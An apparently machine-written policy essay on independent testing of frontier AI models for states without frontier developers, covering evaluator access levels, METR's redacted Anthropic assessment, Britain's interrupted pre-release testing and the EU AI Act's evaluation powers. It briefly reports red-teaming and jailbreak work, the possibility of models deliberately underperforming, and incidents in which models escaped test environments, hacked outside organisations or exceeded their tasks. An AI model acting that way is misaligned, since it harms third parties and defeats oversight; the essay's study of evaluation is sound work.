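# Independent AI Evaluation for States Without Frontier AI

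## Who tests frontier AI, and why most states must take the results on trust

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who did not build them. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluators try to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge how dangerous it is.

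The United States and China are currently the leading powers, meaning states that host frontier developers and can control access to their models. Most other countries are excluded states, which host no frontier developer and have no assured way to obtain a frontier model for testing. The degree of exclusion varies. Britain tests American models before release, by arrangement with the companies, while many governments get access only when the public does. Those governments have to ask someone else whether a new model is dangerous.

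### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is one public account of how evaluators test whether a model could break into computer systems. The AI Security Institute, a British state body, wrote this account when the institute was about a year old and still called the AI Safety Institute.

Evaluators start with a theory of harm, which sets out who would attack, what they would attack, and what help they would need. If they are worried about an unskilled attacker, the prompts should read as though an unskilled person wrote them. They then build a task, often in the "capture the flag" format, in which they hide a piece of text (the flag) in a target computer system and the model has to get in and find it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

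A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools and helps it recover from errors. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They reword the instructions, change the settings and may train the model further on similar problems. They also look for ways round its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They refine these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because otherwise they would overstate what it can do. They also give the same tasks to people or other models as a baseline.

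The institute planned three tiers of testing, with worrying scores leading to slower tests. The first tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including time to check and write up the results. The second adds manual elicitation and some probing by experts, and takes another week or two. The third can take several weeks and may include trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary internet search.

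The institute then publishes its findings. In May 2024 it reported that models could solve simple hacking challenges set for high-school students but struggled with those set for university students. Models have improved enormously since then, but a typical finding is still a sentence or two that depends on many choices the reader never sees.

Those choices matter most when a model fails. A model that captures the flag has the ability, but one that doesn't may either lack it or not have been prompted the right way. The second explanation becomes less likely as evaluators gain skill, time and deeper access. More computing power also helps, because a model that fails once may succeed on the twentieth attempt, but running it twenty times costs more. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the most a determined user might get from a model.

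Even an experienced evaluator can be short of all this. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, described its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and ran a small number of its own tests. Its assessment rested mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this, but much of the summary consists of Anthropic's own numbers, which limits its value as an independent check on them.

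### What evaluators may see

Evaluators usually sort access into three levels. The definitions here follow Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank:

- **Black-box access**: the evaluator sends the model questions and sees only its outputs.
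- **Grey-box access**: the evaluator also sees some of the inner workings, such as the numerical states the model passes through on the way to an answer.
- **White-box access**: the evaluator gets the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make the model what it is), along with its architecture, training data and development documents.

Black-box access is enough to run a capture-the-flag test. It provides much weaker evidence of whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a possibility the AI Security Institute raised early on, because such a model can produce the same output as one that can't do the task. But deeper access gives a careless or hostile evaluator more to leak, so developers limit it.

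Evaluators' access varies in timing as well as depth. Pre-deployment access lets them report while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen safeguards. Evaluators who start on launch day can warn users but are too late to affect the launch.

All of this is evaluation access, which is permission to test a model in order to judge its risks. It is easy to confuse with defensive-use access, which is permission to use a model to find flaws in one's own computer systems. A finance ministry with defensive-use access might find and patch a serious flaw in its tax database. That is valuable, but the ministry has learned about its database rather than the model, and it has gained no right to probe the model's safeguards or share its view of the model publicly. A government could truthfully announce that it has "access" to a frontier model and still have no means of judging it.

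### Who does the testing now

Developers do the first and deepest testing. They have access to the model throughout training and need nobody's permission to examine its internals. But Hurel and colleagues point out that commercial pressure can leave developers with blind spots even when their intentions are good.

A small group of private evaluators has grown up around them. Apollo Research, for example, looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

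States also test frontier AI through bodies usually called AI safety institutes, though some now have "security" in their names. Britain's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. In a written answer of 3 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. He credited strong relationships with the developers and mentioned no legal right of access. US restrictions had interrupted Britain's early access earlier that year. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government turned the center towards national security, and its work now includes looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries'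 AI systems.

Other governments have institutes too. Ten bodies, including the institutes of Singapore, Korea, France, Canada and Kenya and the European Union's AI Office, have belonged to an international network that tests models jointly. Most states are not members, and membership does not guarantee that an institute can run the models itself.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

An excluded state might reasonably answer that it doesn't need to do the testing itself, as long as somebody competent does it and shows their work. In one case in November 2026, nearly everything else had gone well, but the testers' work was not shown.

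METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on how soon much stronger models might arrive and how long governments have to prepare. METR had very good access. Its description, quoted at length by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought, with a good deal of doubt, that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the speed-up.

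Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one plausible reading. Its conclusion therefore depended on how it weighed ambiguous material that outsiders cannot see, so they must rely on METR's judgement more than they would if the evidence pointed one way.

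METR and Anthropic interpreted some of the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A foreign ministry would have had little besides the two organizations' reputations to judge which was right.

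On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up rivals. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, said that the reasons against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Britain has one of the best-connected testing institutes in the world, and its Parliament still had to ask twice. A government with no institute and no Anthropic office in its capital is unlikely to get further.

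Companies do not always black out what matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated there that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, and cut nothing. But in these cases, as in November, the companies decided how open to be. Anthropic chose to be open in October and closed in November.

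### Epistemic dependence

People believe many things for which they have no evidence themselves, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational. If A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to think that A has them, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B has never seen A's evidence and could not follow it. Experts also rely on others in this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

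Relying on METR is not irrational in itself. Governments often rely on outside experts, and a small country's medicines regulator may lean heavily on a larger country's approval. But a belief based on an expert's word is only as good as the grounds for trusting that expert, and those grounds ordinarily include a lot of checking by third parties. Rival physicists can repeat an experiment, and doctors in many countries will notice if a drug does harm. No comparable group can check the redacted part of METR's report. The ministry is also relying indirectly on Anthropic, which chose and supplied much of the data METR used.

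Hardwig also allowed that a layperson who cannot fault an expert's evidence may still fault the expert, for instance for having a stake in the answer. AI looks worse than particle physics in this respect. A developer gains from a finding that its model is safe, because it can then sell the model, but it can also gain from an alarming finding. Evidence that a company's AI is speeding up the company's own research makes it more attractive to investors, and may help it argue for rules that weaker rivals would struggle to meet. Governments of leading powers also have stakes. If the American center reports a backdoor in a Chinese model, the report may be accurate, but officials in Nairobi or Jakarta will still be hearing it from China's competitor.

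The bias can run in either direction, so an outside state can't easily correct for it and has trouble telling a sound warning from one that merely suits whoever issued it. Ignoring every warning would be dangerous, but if the state accepts them all, the leading powers gain a say over which technology it may use.

### What independence requires

Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, starting with financial independence, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That is sensible, but it doesn't address most of what went wrong in November.

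*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for independence. Evaluators must use their own judgement in choosing methods and interpreting results, and must communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep testing new models as they appear.

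Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what evaluators test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that testing requires. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had design authority without infrastructure authority never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions build in some of this result, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The result is still a useful warning for a government that plans to hire good researchers and borrow the infrastructure.

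By this standard METR is partly independent. It forms its own judgements, but the companies give it access to their models and free usage for its tests, and Anthropic controlled the redactions. There is some reason to doubt that this dependence makes METR lenient. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) stated publicly that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. This reflects well on both organisations, but it gives an excluded state nothing to enforce if either behaves differently next time.

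### Four remedies and three tests

Governments and researchers have tried or proposed four main ways to give outside states a judgement of their own:

- **Guaranteed access.** A law or binding agreement obliges developers to open their models to outside evaluators, so that access no longer hangs on goodwill.
- **National and regional institutes.** A state, or several neighbours together, employs its own evaluators and equips them.
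- **A pooled technical secretariat.** The permanent expert staff of an international body, answerable to all its members, does the testing or the analysis on their behalf.
- **Rotating roles.** Members take turns at leading or checking assessments, so that the same few states don't write every finding.

Treaty bodies and scientific panels for nuclear tests, chemical weapons and the climate have used versions of all of these for decades, so there is a record to study.

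Three tests apply to each remedy. The first is feasibility: whether the states concerned can pay for it and staff it, and whether the developers and their host governments would allow it. The second is security risk: what could leak, and how much each additional evaluator raises the chance of a leak. The third is acceptance: whether the remedy makes outside states more willing to believe a finding of risk, even an unwelcome one. Acceptance is the hardest to measure, because states seldom say why they believed something, and often the only evidence is what they did next.

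Byrne's request shows how the tests can conflict. Anthropic could send one committee a confidential copy of the METR report at modest risk, and the committee's members would at least know the basis for METR's conclusion. But if Anthropic sent copies to every government that could claim the same need, the material would very probably reach the rival developers Anthropic had meant to keep it from.

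## Britain's early access to American models, and its interruption in 2026

The AI Security Institute tests American frontier models before release because the developers choose to let it. This testing had become routine by 2026, but the US government interrupted it twice that year, with a legal order in June and a request in September. Britain had no right of access that it could invoke in either case.

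### How the institute gets its models

Britain set up the institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relies instead on voluntary agreements. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the institute has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

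In return for access, the companies get expertise from researchers the institute hired away from DeepMind and other leading labs. As part of the British government, the institute can also draw on national security information that a company doesn't have. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and good recruits. It pays less than the private sector, but Bloomberg ranks it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Few excluded states could match that funding, and the interruption of the institute's access in 2026 suggests that money alone won't secure access.

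Under this arrangement, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, according to CEPA, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, too dangerous for general release. CEPA reports that the UK AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that within a week it published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. CEPA's article is admiring, and its one-line summary of the evaluation leaves out how well defended the test systems were, which matters a great deal for such a claim. Still, other governments badly needed an outside opinion, because without the British report they would have had to rely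 on Anthropic and the US government. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) recalls that the model had prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers.

The institute has also published findings that embarrassed itself and a developer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag task with internet access deliberately switched on and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on by default. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to keep such incidents quiet, so the report counts in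 the institute's favour.

### June: an order and a directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for sharing those models with the government. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it gives no authority to create a mandatory licence.

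Nothing in it stopped a company from showing a model to Britain. But it gave the US government first access and left the institute's position unclear, because it did not mention allied governments' testers. The stated purpose of the partners' early access was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which sounds much more like access for defensive use than permission to evaluate a model.

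The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and because there are no public criteria for a trusted partner. A foreign institute therefore can't tell how to qualify. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel similarly argues that "trusted partner" can work as a political label rather than a technical level of access.

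On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations. A week later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that made it fit for general use. The institute had helped test those safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), posted that day that the team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", The Stack reported. A jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards, and a universal one works across a wide range of requests. Three days later, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The two statements can both be true, but Anthropic's is more reassuring when read alone.

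On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world under an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed the technique and considered it minor because it turned up only simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

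As worded, the directive shut out the institute's British staff along with every other foreigner. Britain's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Export specialists questioned whether the directive was legal, because foreign customers use these models remotely and nobody physically exports anything. Those doubts didn't help Britain, because Anthropic complied the same day despite disagreeing with the directive.

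The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Fable 5 was due back worldwide on 1 July. The release log on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records the return of Mythos 5 only to "a set of US organizations".

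### September: a request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. It did not explain the decision further. The promise to cooperate over future models may have influenced the decision, but that is a guess. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Yet at about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before the public release.

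On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though neither company confirmed it.

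A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless the American testers had already finished testing it.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, but had no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or either company. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access and said that Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed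 about the permanence of any outcome".

The usual figure for this interruption is 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was probably closer to six weeks, because the institute had lacked access since the model's launch.

Testing and publication have since resumed. On 23 October the institute published a further investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic released its own assessment alongside it. In a written answer on 3 December, the government said that pre-deployment testing continues, which is also consistent with a real reversal of the interruption. None of this shows how many models the institute now receives, or how long before release it gets them.

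### Should the US go first?

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. This is a reasonable aim. A model that can break into networks is dangerous to anyone who hasn't patched theirs, and American agencies are obvious targets. Each additional holder also adds a place from which the model, or knowledge of what it can do, might leak. Britain also uses frontier AI to protect its government systems, and Narayan said that two pilot projects had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

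But if American officials test a model alone for the full 30 days and the developer then releases it immediately, the institute gets no time with it before the public does. A developer in a close race has a strong reason to release immediately. Brief access at the end wouldn't be enough either, because the institute's deepest tests can take several weeks. The two governments could instead test at the same time. The added risk would be that a British tester could leak something a few weeks earlier than would otherwise be possible. That risk seems small for an institute that companies had already trusted with many unreleased models, though it would be larger for a new institute with no record of keeping secrets.

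The more serious objection is that a check is weak if the government being checked can suspend it. The US government doesn't build these models, but it wants American companies to lead, and it has its own public position on which models are dangerous. If it can also decide which models the institute can access, the institute's published reports will cover only those Washington has allowed. An official in Jakarta who found no British warning about Mythos 5.1 in September could conclude nothing from that, because the institute didn't have the model.

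The threat of losing access could also make the institute more cautious about what it publishes. Davies's post and the August report are evidence against this. But outsiders can see only the criticism the institute published, so they cannot tell whether it held anything back.

Goodwill still has some value. Bradley called the institute's partnership with the US government "very robust" and traced it to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. That relationship did not win Britain an exemption in June, but it probably helped in October, when Britain regained access within weeks. Narayan also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Most excluded states have no comparable relationship with the US.

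### What a guarantee would need

The most obvious guarantee is a contract in which the institute and a developer agree how many days of access the institute gets before each release, how deep that access goes, and whether it includes a version with the safeguards off. Such a contract would have had some force in September, when the White House was only making a request, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have replied that they were already bound. It would have been useless in June, because a company can't escape its own government's legal orders by signing a contract with another government. The agreements the institute already had, whatever their terms, did not get it access to Mythos 5.1.

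A treaty would bind the American government itself. Washington could promise to exempt the institute from export controls on AI models and to let British tests run alongside its own. Britain asked for an exemption in June but did not get one. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that American and EU officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that same month, but Washington made no commitments. Even a willing administration would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, and the June directive was a national security measure. A treaty might still help by requiring notice and a stated reason, neither of which Britain got in 2026.

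One reason the US might sign is that the other side has something it needs. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) recommend that middle powers look for supply-chain leverage, meaning control of something that frontier AI developers can't easily get elsewhere. They argue that how much this leverage matters depends on the speed of AI progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

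These two variables give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies build systems that others can't copy, and the US has the means and motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in the events of June. Their other scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations.

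The same two variables help to show when leverage would matter for evaluation in particular:

- **Fast progress, large gap.** Leverage matters most here. No open model is a good substitute for the restricted one, and a short delay can use up the whole period before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a dispute over one model can easily run into the launch of the next.
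- **Slow progress, large gap.** A state still needs permission to test the best models, but it can afford to negotiate for it. Losing a few weeks does less harm when a model stays at the frontier for years.
- **Fast progress, small gap.** Open models come close to the best ones, and evaluators can download them and examine the weights without asking anyone. They need staff and computing power to keep up more than they need leverage.
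- **Slow progress, small gap.** Leverage adds the least, because good substitutes are available and there is time to study them.

Even if the gap is small, testing an open model can't show whether the safeguards on a particular closed model work. An institute would still need access to the closed model.

Leverage also has to be usable. Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors gave it an industry that frontier AI depends on, but threatening to withhold chips over a delayed safety test would be far out of proportion and would hurt Taiwan too. Interdependence probably works better by making Washington reluctant to cut a partner off in the first place. A state in that position must also ask for evaluation access, since a promise that covered only the use of a model would protect its banks and hospitals from another interruption like the one in June but wouldn't help its evaluators. Most excluded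 states have no such position in the supply chain.

Britain could pass a law without American consent requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them there, much as the European Union has given itself a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models. Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. To cover models like Mythos, the law could perhaps require any developer that sells the more heavily safeguarded version of a model to give evaluators the other version too.

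If Washington then forbade this, the developer would have to break American law or leave the British market. Anthropic's behaviour in June suggests it would leave. British hospitals and financial firms lost Fable 5 without warning that month, and under such a law they could lose it again because their own government had insisted on testing it. Britain's market is also much smaller than the European Union's, so a company could give it up more easily.

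## The European Union's legal right to evaluate models

The European Union has the large market that Britain lacks, and it has used that market to give itself a legal right of access to models. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and test it, but four months later it had announced no tests. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, but it got access through negotiation.

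### What the AI Office can demand

Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, have the heaviest duties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

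*Article 92* gives the AI Office the right to test models. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, the office may evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 don't settle whether the provider is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can ask for access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

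That last phrase is open to interpretation, so the Commission spelled it out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds and make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the power over logging because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. On paper, the AI Office controls both the design of a test and the access needed to run it, which voluntary evaluators rarely do. It can't routinely demand weights, though, because the access has to suit each evaluation's purpose.

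The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call or take them directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. These criteria could rule out many of the people best able to do the work. Uuk had proposed admitting people straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that, but the final regulation has no such transition period.

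A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 101 of the Act applies this ceiling to refusals of both information and access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for them. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

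### When the powers began

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but that exemption doesn't cover the frontier models of 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left these dates unchanged. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms both delays and gives 2 August as the start of enforcement. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks every passage the Omnibus changed, marks none in Article 92. The detailed rules on access followed on 10 August, according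 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The AI Office will probably carry out only a small share of the outside testing itself. Providers can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. The Code relies partly on external evaluators, who get access from the developer and are separate from the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92.

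Such evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, meaning access suited to the risk they are assessing. Someone checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers may need only its outputs, while someone investigating whether a model is speeding up the company's own research needs internal records. This principle is sensible but doesn't settle how deep the access should go, how long it should last, or who resolves disagreements between the evaluator and the company.

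The AI Office was still asking these questions on 27 November 2026, when it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access "could be appropriate", and gives unreleased models, training data and incident records as examples. It also asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a company might redact their reports, and whether a report should disclose if the redactions affect its conclusions. METR had to negotiate that last point with Anthropic on its own.

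The AI Office has made more progress on defining who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes the current version as open to change. The AI Office will struggle to fine a company for giving these evaluators too little access until it settles what access they need.

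### Requests for information, but no evaluation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Some questions concerned copyright. Others covered security, including the access that developers give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

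In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices. It also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged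 the EU to go beyond information requests and start evaluating models.

One explanation for the delay is that the Commission prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice". It can evaluate a model to check compliance only after information requests have fallen short. But Article 92 does not require this for investigations of systemic risk, so the AI Office could probably have started testing sooner.

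Large fines can get the AI Office access to a model, but it may not have had enough people to test one. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5

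When Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026, no EU body had access to it. The Next Web reports that thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in May, calling for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get the model, and that Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once new powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

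Anthropic made its offer before those powers took effect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that at the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its scheme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to secure their software. The two sides then spent more than three months negotiating the terms. They had to arrange secure access on the European side and settle how far Anthropic could access EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US directive of June, which barred foreigners from using the model, added to the delay.

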